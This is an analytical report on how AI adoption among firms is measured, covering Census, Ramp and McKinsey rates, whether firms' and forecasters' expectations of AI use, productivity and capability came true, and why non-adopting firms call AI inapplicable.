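Ramp, a company that handles business spending, measures AI adoption from payment records, which do not depend on anyone's memory or opinion of AI. It counts a customer as an adopter if the customer paid for an AI product or service during the month. Its index covers more than 85,000 American businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the rate as 55.9% in September 2026. Ramp's monthly update, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), shows that it rose to 56.8% in October.

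In the two weeks to 20 September, the Census rate was 23.8%, less than half of Ramp's. Some of the gap may come from Ramp's longer period, or from firms that pay for a subscription and hardly use it. But Ramp's method also undercounts AI use, because it leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, both of which a firm could report to the Census Bureau. Ramp's rate is most likely higher because its customers are unusual. Firms that run their spending through a newer financial platform are probably more inclined to buy new software than the average firm.

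The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) nevertheless presents the result as "more than half of all businesses" paying for AI. The St. Louis Fed does explain that the index misses free tools, and it titles the underlying data series "Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Ramp Businesses". A reader who stops at the opening sentence will still come away with a central bank source for a rate more than twice the Census Bureau's for the same month.

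Payment data are better at showing how unevenly firms spend. In October, the median Ramp customer spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was $10,200. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

The shares for individual AI companies overlap. In October, 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI at all. At least 28.6% of customers, or about half of those that paid for AI, must therefore have paid both companies. They may still be comparing products, or their teams may prefer different ones.

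### McKinsey's nine in ten

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports the highest rate of AI use among the well-known surveys, with nearly nine in ten respondents saying that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press account, McKinsey ran the survey online from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and received 1,719 responses from 97 countries. About 36% of respondents worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion.

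McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world economic output, so an answer counts for more if it comes from a country with a large economy and few replies. The weighting adjusts for country but not for firm size, so a respondent from a multinational counts as much as one from a ten-person workshop in the same country. More than a third of the sample comes from billion-dollar organisations, which are a tiny fraction of the world's businesses.

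The presence of large firms in McKinsey's sample does not account for the whole result. In the spring of 2026, the Census Bureau found that 37% of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI, so even a sample made up entirely of such firms would be far below nine in ten on the Bureau's question. People who choose to answer McKinsey's survey on AI may be more interested in the subject than their colleagues are. A whole corporation also counts as using AI if one team uses it regularly, and larger organisations are more likely to have such a team.

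The same survey found much lower figures for more demanding uses of AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, meaning they had moved beyond trying them out, up from 27% the year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The shares were lower still in any single business function, ranging from 12% in IT to 3% in manufacturing. A company can therefore be among McKinsey's nine in ten while using AI for very little of its work.

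### How much of their work firms give to AI

A firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI and one where the manager uses it for newsletters give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The extra Census questions from the winter of 2025–26 covered 15 business functions, and 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer. If 18% of all firms used AI, then about 10% used it in one to three functions and 8% in four or more.

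Counting the functions in which a firm uses AI favours large firms. A shop with two employees may hardly have three separate functions, so it counts as a limited user even if it uses AI for all of them. A firm may also gain more from one important use than from six trivial ones. The count measures how widely a firm uses AI, but it is a poor guide to how much the firm benefits.

Workers mostly use AI for tasks involving text. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% mentioned writing or editing, 50% looking up information or technical help, and 47% analysing documents. About 65% reported three or fewer tasks. Two-thirds of firms using AI said that it helped people with their tasks without replacing any or creating new ones. Bonney and colleagues found that 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks had replaced only a small number.

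Surveys of individuals give a similar impression. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, but 12% of all workers had used it every day or nearly every day of the previous week. Among the executives in the Atlanta survey, 35% used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for between one and five hours. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". They found that workers in many occupations used generative AI for many tasks, but in most of these occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers used it, even when colleagues doing very similar work did.

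These figures are for late 2025, and some are changing quickly. The number of daily users grew by 32% in a year, about as fast as the number of users overall. Data from one winter aren't enough to tell whether shallow use is an early stage, with people starting on one task and adding others, or as much use as many jobs allow.

### Choosing a figure

Each of these rates is a reasonable answer to a particular question:

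| Question | Who supplied the data | Weighting | Rate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many American firms use AI? | Firms answering the Census Bureau | Each firm counts once | 25.0% | 19 October–1 November 2026 |
| How many American workers are at firms that say they use AI in a business function? | Firms answering the Census Bureau | By employment | 32% | November 2025–January 2026 |
| How many American workers might have access to AI at work, at most? | Executives answering the Atlanta survey | By employment | 78% | November 2025 |
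| How many American workers use generative AI for work? | Workers | Each worker counts once | 41% | November 2025 |
| How many of Ramp's customers pay for AI? | Payment records | Each customer counts once | 56.8% | October 2026 |
| How many of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations that use AI regularly? | Respondents in 97 countries | By national output | Nearly 90% | May–June 2026 |

Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses that use AI, the worker survey for the share of workers who use it, and the Atlanta survey as an upper bound on access to it. McKinsey's survey is most useful for comparing large organisations from one year to the next, if the same kinds of people keep answering it.

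The choice also affects how a forecast is judged. If someone had predicted in 2023 that half of American businesses would be using AI by the autumn of 2026, the expectation gap would be +25 percentage points against the Census rate but −7 points against Ramp's. The Census rate is the right one here because the forecast was about businesses in general. But companies selling AI software have an obvious reason to quote Ramp or McKinsey, and critics of the industry have a reason to quote the Census Bureau.

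Headlines can also mislead by understating AI use. In September 2025, Gizmodo reported that AI adoption at large American companies had declined, based on a slight fall in the Census rate for firms with over 250 employees. In a widely shared chart from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, that rate fell from around 14% to 12% over the summer. The chart averaged six surveys at a time to smooth out chance variation. Later that year, each survey received roughly 20,000 responses, of which about 2%, or some 440, came from firms of this size. If the summer's samples were similar, each average on the chart had a margin of error of at least 1.3 points, so a two-point fall was only a little larger than chance could produce.

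The figures also came from the old question about producing goods or services, so they could not show whether large firms were using less AI in marketing, IT or anything else. Under the broader wording, around 30% of these firms used AI in February 2026 and 40.7% did by early October. Apollo's chart showed the data accurately, but anyone who took it to mean that large companies were losing interest in AI underestimated how much they would use it.

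## Whether expectations came true

The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI now and whether they expect to in the next six months, so each round's forecast can be checked against a later round. Most of these forecasts have been close. It is harder to check whether firms gained what they expected from AI, but few report having met their goals. Many people who forecast AI's capabilities, by contrast, expected too little.

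### Firms' forecasts of their own use

In July 2026, Highfill and Samuels, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, tested the Census forecasts by comparing the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, they found that adoption was slower than expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently close to expectations. On average, the forecasts came within two percentage points of actual use, but accuracy varied greatly between industries, according to the bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*.

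TechInformed, a technology news site, reports the paper's figures for 2023 and late 2025. Allen provides a comparison for early 2025. For spring 2026, the expected share comes from Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* and the observed share comes from the Census Bureau's latest count.

| Forecast made | Expected | Observed six months later | Expectation gap | Question wording |
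|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2023 | Growth of over 25% in the share using AI | Growth of 14% | At least +11 points of growth | Producing goods or services |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% of firms | About 9% | About 0 | Producing goods or services |
| October–December 2025 | Over 20% of firms | Just over 21% | About −1 point | Any business function |
| Late April 2026 | At most 23% of firms | 25.0% | −2 points or lower | Any business function |

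The gap for 2023 looks large because it compares growth rates. If 4% of firms used AI at the start, firms expected that share to reach at least 5%, and it reached about 4.6%, roughly half a percentage point less. The 14% growth figure is also hard to reconcile with the Bureau's own rates, which rose by nearly half, from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. Averaging over whole quarters or over industries might explain the difference. The early overestimate is therefore less certain than the close matches since then.

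An average error of two points is also about what a forecast of no change would have produced. Under the old wording, the national rate rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, or about two points every six months. Firms' answers did contain some information, though. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, points out that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, about six months before actual use sped up.

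The November 2025 change of wording broadened the question, so firms that made a forecast in the summer of 2025 answered a narrower question than the one they answered six months later. Comparing those answers would make adoption appear to exceed expectations by about seven points, even if every firm had predicted its own behaviour perfectly. Researchers would have to exclude this effect before concluding that adoption exceeded forecasts that winter.

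The questions also cover different periods. Firms forecast whether they will be using AI "during the next six months", but later report only on the previous two weeks. If a firm predicts that it will use AI, tries it in the third month and gives it up in the fourth, its forecast was right, but it counts as a non-user at the end. Yes-or-no forecasts can also understate adoption. If 100 firms each think they have a 30% chance of adopting AI, all 100 may answer no, though about 30 will probably adopt it.

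Firms' forecasting mistakes can cancel out in national totals. If four firms abandon their plans while four others adopt AI unexpectedly, the total matches the forecast even though eight firms were wrong. The Census sample would allow a stricter test because each firm answers several times in a year, so researchers could compare its forecast with its later answer.

Firms in finance and in professional services, which include law and consulting, underestimated how much their use of AI would grow between late 2025 and mid-2026. According to Goldschlag, both industries had expected a rise of about three percentage points from November 2025, while manufacturing, wholesale trade and education had expected five or six. His estimates for single industries have standard errors of one to three points, so a small gap between expected and actual growth in one industry may be due to chance.

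Firms' longer-term forecasts look too low. On average, 69% of the firms surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues already used AI, and 75% expected to use it within the next three years. In Britain, the only one of the four countries with an earlier survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% in about nine months. At a similar pace, the other countries would pass 75% well before the three years were over.

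### What executives have gained and expect to gain

Yotzov and colleagues also asked executives what AI had done to their firms over the past three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment and 89% reported none on productivity, defined as sales volume per employee. The researchers had given both shares as "over 80%" in the first version of their paper and revised them in March 2026.

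They calculated average effects by converting answers into numbers. Executives who reported a large effect, meaning more than 5%, counted as 7.5%, those who reported a small one counted as 2.5%, and those who reported none counted as zero. For the next three years, 25% of firms expected a small gain in productivity, 12% expected a large one and 60% expected none. If the other 3% expected small losses, the average is:

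expected gain = 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.12 × 7.5 − 0.03 × 2.5 = 1.45%

This is close to the published average of 1.4%. The 12% of firms with high hopes account for more than half of that figure. The average also depends on the numbers the researchers assigned to executives' answers. It would have been 1.75% if they had counted a large gain as 10%.

| Country | Firms using AI | No effect on productivity in past three years | Expected productivity gain in next three years |
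|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |

Executives do not seem to form these expectations by extrapolating from their own results. Australian firms used AI least but reported the largest average gain so far, 0.49%, and expected a little under twice that over the next three years. American firms reported a gain of less than 0.3% and expected about eight times that. American executives may have been following American coverage of AI, or may have known that newer models could do more. The survey does not distinguish between these explanations.

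Across the four countries, the average gain so far was 0.29%. The 1.4% forecast covers a different period, which runs until about the end of 2028, and no one asked these executives in 2022 what they expected by 2025. The difference between the two numbers therefore doesn't show whether expectations came true. British firms raised their forecast from 1.5% to 1.9% during 2025, although most had seen no effect yet.

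Executives and employees expected AI to have opposite effects on employment, so at least one group is likely to be wrong. Executives in the four countries expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while about 3,000 American employees expected it to add 0.5%. American executives, who are a fairer comparison, expected a cut of 1.2%.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. On average, the executives estimated that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 and would raise it by 3.0% in 2026.

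The researchers also calculated productivity from the changes in revenue and employment that executives attributed to AI. If AI raises a firm's revenue by 1% and reduces its staff by 0.5%, revenue per worker rises by about 1.5%. By this measure, productivity rose in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services, both well below 1.8%.

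Baslandze and colleagues think the extra gain is real but does not yet show in company accounts. A team that finishes its reports faster may take a year to turn the time saved into sales, and better customer service may keep clients without raising this year's revenue. But executives may have overestimated the gain. The revenue-based figure does not settle which explanation is right, because it still depends on executives' judgement of how much revenue came from AI.

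Most of the gains were at firms that invested to develop new products or reach customers better, rather than only to cut costs. Highfill and Samuels found something similar when they compared early adopters' stated reasons for using AI in 2016–2018 with later statistics for their industries. Productivity later grew relatively fast in industries where firms had often wanted to expand their range of goods or services. Labour's contribution to growth did not fall significantly in industries where firms had wanted to automate work. Industry-wide statistics are a rough test, because most firms in these industries did not use AI at the time, and TechInformed reports that the authors warn some results may not be robust.

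### Returns and targets

A firm can become more productive and still lose money on AI if the tools cost more than they bring in. Between January and April 2026, the consulting firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with annual revenue of at least $50 million. Only 22% of organisations had scaled AI successfully across several business units or taken what Gartner calls an AI-first approach. Even so, 85% of department heads planned to spend more in 2026, and about 11% of organisations did not know what their department had spent on AI in 2025.

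Gartner reports that "high performers" got positive returns from 81% of their AI projects. But it defines high performers partly as companies that constantly measure returns and drop projects that do badly. Dropping those projects raises the success rate among the remaining ones, even if the companies' initial choices were no better than anyone else's. Low performers did not know the return on 29% of their projects, so some of their successes may be missing from the count. TechInformed notes that Gartner's release does not specify how large a return must be to count as positive. Gartner also sells advice on managing AI, so it has an interest in concluding that careful management improves returns.

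About 44% of computing department leaders pursued automated code generation, and Gartner gives a figure of 23% for positive returns from it. If the 23% is a share of all leaders, roughly half of those who tried it saw positive returns. If it is a share of those who tried it, fewer than a quarter did. Gartner's main point is that the most popular uses rarely brought the best returns. Code generation was the only use in the top three for both popularity and returns.

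A gloomier headline followed in October, *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity and savings goals* (Moore, 2026). This comes closer to measuring an expectation gap than a rate of return does, because a goal is an expectation that the firm set itself. The size of the gap remains unknown, since a company that hoped to save 30% and saved 25% missed its goal, and so did one that saved nothing. As with the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail, much depends on how demanding the standard for success was.

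### More code than software

In programming, researchers can measure gains without asking executives. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. Each developer who adopted a tool was compared with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

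The tools came in three generations. The earliest suggested the next few lines as the developer typed, later ones edited code alongside the developer, and the newest worked alone on an assigned task. The estimated effect of adopting all three was large for code and much smaller for finished software:

| Measure of work | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
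| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so anyone who expected releases to rise as much as commits would have been wrong by 150 percentage points. Expecting no extra software would also have been wrong, since a 30% rise in releases is large by the standards of most industries.

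Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, decide what to build and prepare it for users. The researchers estimate how easily extra code can replace human effort with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At 1, a shortage of one can be made up by more of the other fairly easily, and near 0 hardly at all. Their estimate is 0.25. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights, chosen here for illustration, output is:

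output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 comes from the estimate of 0.25, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. Further progress in writing code therefore adds little until AI also takes over some of the reviewing, which the newest tools have begun to do.

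The developers chose when to adopt AI, so some may have adopted it at the start of a busy project. Demirer and colleagues matched them with developers who had been similarly active for the previous 12 weeks. As a check, they ran the same test on coding tools without AI. The comparison does not cover software that companies build for their own use, where many firms would expect to benefit.

The number of new apps rose from mid-2025 in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, though hardly at all in one of them. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The data do not show whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to find the good ones.

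### Why gains may arrive late

Economists have seen a gap between new technology and measured productivity before. In 1987 Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". According to Fortune, American productivity growth had fallen from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% afterwards, even as firms bought computers. Growth picked up again from 1995. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026) counts about 13 years between Solow's remark and a consensus on information technology's effect on productivity.

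American factories began switching from steam to electric power in the 1890s, but electricity overtook steam only around 1920, according to Rinehart's (2026) testimony to the US Senate. New technologies spread slowly partly because factories and offices are arranged around the old ones. If AI drafts a company's contracts, for example, employees will still wait for the same signatures unless someone changes the approval rules. A Gartner (2026) analyst said that in purchasing departments, gains from generative AI stay with individual employees until managers redesign roles and processes. Among firms that had not invested in AI, 36% told Baslandze and colleagues that their workers were not yet trained to use it.

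Light use also limits the gain. American employees in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If AI let them do 50% more in those hours, they would gain 0.9 hours of work, or a little over 2% of a 40-hour week. Their firm would gain that much only if all the time saved went into work that customers paid for. An executive who reports no visible effect after a year or two of such use may be right.

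The histories of computers and electricity don't prove that AI's gains are coming. People cite these technologies because both eventually produced gains, and a technology that never did would have looked much the same in its early years. The apparent delay is a reason not to judge AI's benefits too soon, but it doesn't show how large they will be.

National statistics have not settled whether expectations of AI came true. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of Apollo, wrote that AI was everywhere "except in the incoming macroeconomic data", while the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025 and saw this as the start of the payoff from AI, according to Fortune. One year is a short record, and productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, found that output since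 2020 had grown more strongly where workers in a given state and industry reported more use of AI. The pattern did not appear when they used the Census Bureau's figures for industries, and they do not claim that AI caused the stronger growth.

Some forecasts of AI's total effect on productivity differ so much that at least one must be badly wrong. Yotzov and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise American total factor productivity, or output relative to labour and capital together, by at most 0.66% over ten years. They also cite a 2023 forecast that generative AI alone could raise labour productivity by 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade, or about 16% in total. The two use different measures of productivity, but this is too small a difference to explain a 24-fold gap.

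### How executives' reports can err

Executives have a good record of forecasting their own firms' results. Yotzov and colleagues found that respondents' year-ahead forecasts of sales and employment closely matched the outcomes, and Baslandze and colleagues found the same for sales, prices and wages. But firms measure their sales every month, while almost none can measure how much they would have sold without AI. Executives who forecast sales very well may still be poor at estimating how much AI affects them.

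The executives' answers about the past could understate AI's effect. An executive who thinks AI may have added half a percent to sales will probably tick "no impact", and thousands of such answers would hide a real average gain. Executives also may not know that a clerk finishes invoices in half the time with a personal chatbot, especially if the clerk doesn't mention it.

The perceived gains could also be too high. An executive who approved a large AI budget has a reason to believe it worked, and may credit AI with growth that came from a new product or a competitor's failure. Such optimism might produce a gap about as large as the one between the 1.8% gain that finance chiefs perceived and the 0.4–0.8% implied by revenue, although delayed sales could produce it too.

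The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the two surveys. The finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported a gain of 1.8% in one year, about six times what Yotzov and colleagues found over three years. Baslandze and colleagues asked for a percentage change in labour productivity, whereas Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee and offered five broad answers. Anyone quoting either number as the effect of AI should say what the executives were asked to estimate. A stronger test would introduce AI in randomly chosen branches of a company first and compare their accounts with those of the other branches.

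### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

Forecasts about ability are easier to check than reports of benefits, because a model either passes a test by a given date or does not. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chances of many future events. Some were experts on the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

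| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An unlikely event is no proof of a bad forecast, since things with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 tries. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score:

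Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecast therefore scores 0, and a guess of 50% scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, so both groups would have done much better by guessing 50%. The errors on the four questions were not independent, however, because all four depended on how fast language models would improve, which the forecasters misjudged.

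The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So the forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. Cheap hydrogen and carbon capture require companies to build plants, whereas a single laboratory can raise an AI test score by releasing one model.

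Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the existing trend. In mathematics, AI systems soon went beyond tests with known answers after the tournament. Ten months after the Olympiad result, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and other systems had by then solved several smaller open problems. The 2022 forecasts would not have prepared readers for these results.

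AI progress was still outpacing forecasts in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel to forecast the length of the software tasks that AI could complete by the end of the year. The research group METR measures length by the time a human expert would need, and counts the longest tasks at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by December, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR recorded 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's forecast for December, and most of the rise that experts expected over eight months had come in less than three weeks.

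Panel members have revised their views upwards, though not by much. Among experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share whose most likely outcome was that AI would be the "technology of the century" by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The definition was strict, requiring AI to beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Nobody can score these dates yet, but the record on shorter questions is a reason to suspect that they are too late. However, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between accuracy on short-term questions and views about long-term risks, so success with one kind of forecast is weak evidence about another.

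### Where enthusiasts went wrong

People with high expectations of AI predicted its abilities more accurately, but some of their predictions were still too high and others too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined the predictions of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

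| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Expectation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
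| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | +1.4 points |

The mathematics forecast was almost exact, but it looked only one year ahead, and the survey's organisers could tell later participants that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached 24%. The 2022 forecasters had to look three years ahead, and they made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed. On security, some respondents expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores because they would attract scrutiny, and others based their forecasts on the difficulty of the test instead of extending the trend.

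The largest surprise was how much the companies' revenue grew. Respondents underestimated it partly because the survey put the companies' combined revenue at $4.7 billion a year when it had reached about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but even triple the correct figure would have been $19.2 billion, far short of the result. Respondents also greatly overestimated how many Americans would see technology as the country's main problem. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

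Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive have moved back and forth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks forecasters including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. Both moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. Newspaper readers who saw only the 2025 change might have concluded that enthusiasts no longer expected fast progress.

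### Ability and diffusion

Much of the confusion comes from treating "the impact of AI" as a single forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) points out that such predictions combine how capable AI will become with how far it will spread through the economy. An invented example shows how errors in the two can offset each other. Suppose the gain to an economy is the share of work that AI could do, times the share of that work for which firms use it, times the share of the time saved that turns into useful output:

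forecast: 30% × 50% × 80% = 12%

result: 60% × 20% × 50% = 6%

The forecaster predicted twice the gain that occurred but only half of AI's actual ability. A critic who attributed the smaller gain to AI being less capable than advertised would have been wrong about the cause.

AI can improve faster than firms adopt it. The record for mathematics improves when one laboratory's best model solves one more problem, and anyone can read about it that day, but the adoption rate rises only as millions of firms separately find a task, train staff, check the results and change their routines. News coverage shows far more of the first process than the second because reporters follow launches and seldom return to see what became of them.

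Many forecasters seem to take this difference into account when researchers ask them directly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median respondents in five groups, including academic economists and employees of AI companies, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Official and private baseline forecasts for the medium run were about 2.0%. Anthropic's staff seemed far more optimistic, with a median of 17.1% growth in 2030, but researchers calculated that figure from their answers to other questions. Someone who believes that AI will soon do most office work may still doubt that the economy will grow accordingly, and only a direct question about growth would reveal that doubt.

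The evidence that people overestimated how widely AI would spread is weaker than the evidence that they underestimated its ability. Firms' six-month forecasts of their own AI use were close, except perhaps in 2023, and recent ones were slightly too low. The clearer disappointments were in what firms got out of AI after adopting it, as with the missed goals and the code that never became software. Spending on AI grew much faster than even enthusiasts had forecast. It can rise sharply while the number of firms using AI rises slowly, because a small minority of firms accounts for most of the spending.

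## Whether organisations need machine learning

A firm that does not use AI may be slow to adopt it, or may have nothing worth using it for. Adoption rates do not distinguish between these cases, or show which firms pay for AI they don't need. Better evidence comes from the reasons non-users give and from comparing the cost of automating a task with the wages it would save. Firms' job advertisements and the methods their analysts use are also evidence of need, though less direct.

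### Why firms say they do not use AI

In the winter of 2023–24, the Census Bureau asked American firms that did not plan to use AI why not. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that 80.9% said AI was not applicable to their business, while only 7.3% cited a lack of knowledge about what AI could do. Inapplicability was also the most common reason in an earlier Census survey covering 2016–2018.

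Fewer firms answered "not applicable" in the winter of 2025–26. The share was 61.6%, according to *The New AI Divide*, in which the office-rental company WeWork tabulated the Bureau's results. Firms also cited a limited understanding of AI (22%), privacy and security (20.7%), and the immaturity of the technology (13%). The share answering "not applicable" was 63.3% among firms with one to four employees and 42.2% among those with 250 or more.

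JBizNews' *U.S. Census Bureau Finds Only 18% of American Businesses Are Using AI* (2026) gives a much higher figure for the smallest firms, nearly 82%. That is close to the 2023–24 result for firms of all sizes, so the site may have mixed up the two surveys. State officials' reading of the newer data supports the lower figure. In *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, Smith reports that about 63% of the state's firms with no plans for AI thought it did not apply to them, while only 7% mentioned cost.

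These percentages leave out firms that already use AI, plan to, or have not decided. Nationally, 56.2% of firms had no plans to use AI in the next six months and 22.2% were unsure, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. The share of all firms that had ruled AI out as inapplicable is therefore:

56.2% × 61.6% = 34.6%

About one in three American employers thought they had no use for AI, although fewer than one in five were using it at the time.

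### What "not applicable" can mean

An owner who ticks "not applicable" may have no task that AI could do or, as Bonney and colleagues acknowledge, may not know what AI could do. They mention barbers, nail salons and dry cleaners as businesses that may not yet see a use for AI. A barber could still use a chatbot to answer messages about appointments.

The drop from 80.9% to 61.6% doesn't settle the matter, because the Bureau had meanwhile widened its questions from producing goods or services to any business function, and the barber could honestly have answered the two versions differently. But the firms that adopted AI between the surveys were presumably the ones with the clearest uses for it, so their leaving the group of non-users should have raised the share answering "not applicable". Instead that share fell and the share admitting a lack of knowledge tripled, as one would expect if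 some firms had earlier answered "not applicable" when they knew too little to judge.

Other surveys of small businesses disagree about why owners don't use AI. *The Main Street AI Paradox*, by AEO, an American association that supports very small firms, reports that people who run a business alone were no more likely than employers to lack technical skills, and that their main obstacle was doubt about AI's relevance. But ICIC, a nonprofit that supports businesses in poorer urban areas, found that almost three-quarters of small-business owners without AI blamed a lack of knowledge of new digital tools, more than three times the share in the Census data. Owners may find it easier to admit to falling behind on "digital tools" in general than to select lack of knowledge from a list that also offers "not applicable".

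The owner's answer may also have been right at the time and later become wrong. A translation agency might have tried the software available in 2022, rejected it with good reason, and found the 2026 version good enough.

Following the same firms over time would help to separate these explanations. If a firm answers "not applicable" in January and by October uses AI for a task it had all along, it did have a suitable task. If the tool it adopted already existed in January, the owner probably hadn't known about it or had misjudged it. If not, the technology had changed. A randomised trial would give stronger evidence. Researchers could give half of a group of non-users a free tool and a demonstration for their own trade, and see how many kept using it once they had to pay.

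National totals give only limited evidence of whether organisations need machine learning. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, AI use did not change significantly among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026. Among firms with one to four employees, however, the rate rose from below 20% that spring to about 23% by early October. Some very small firms had evidently found a use for AI, but they may previously have been undecided.

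Low use of a technology, even for generations, does not prove either that organisations are slow to adopt it or that they do not need it. The first industrial robot came into use in 1961, and Goldschlag notes that 60 years later only 12% of American manufacturing establishments used robots, compared with 31% of those making transportation equipment. He presents this as slow diffusion, but it could equally reflect limited need, since a factory that makes small batches of many different things gets much less from a robot than a car plant does.

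### The cost test

A task can suit AI well and still not be worth automating. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often this happens with computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images. Earlier studies had estimated how much work was "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI might be able to do it, whereas this paper examines whether automating the work would save a firm money.

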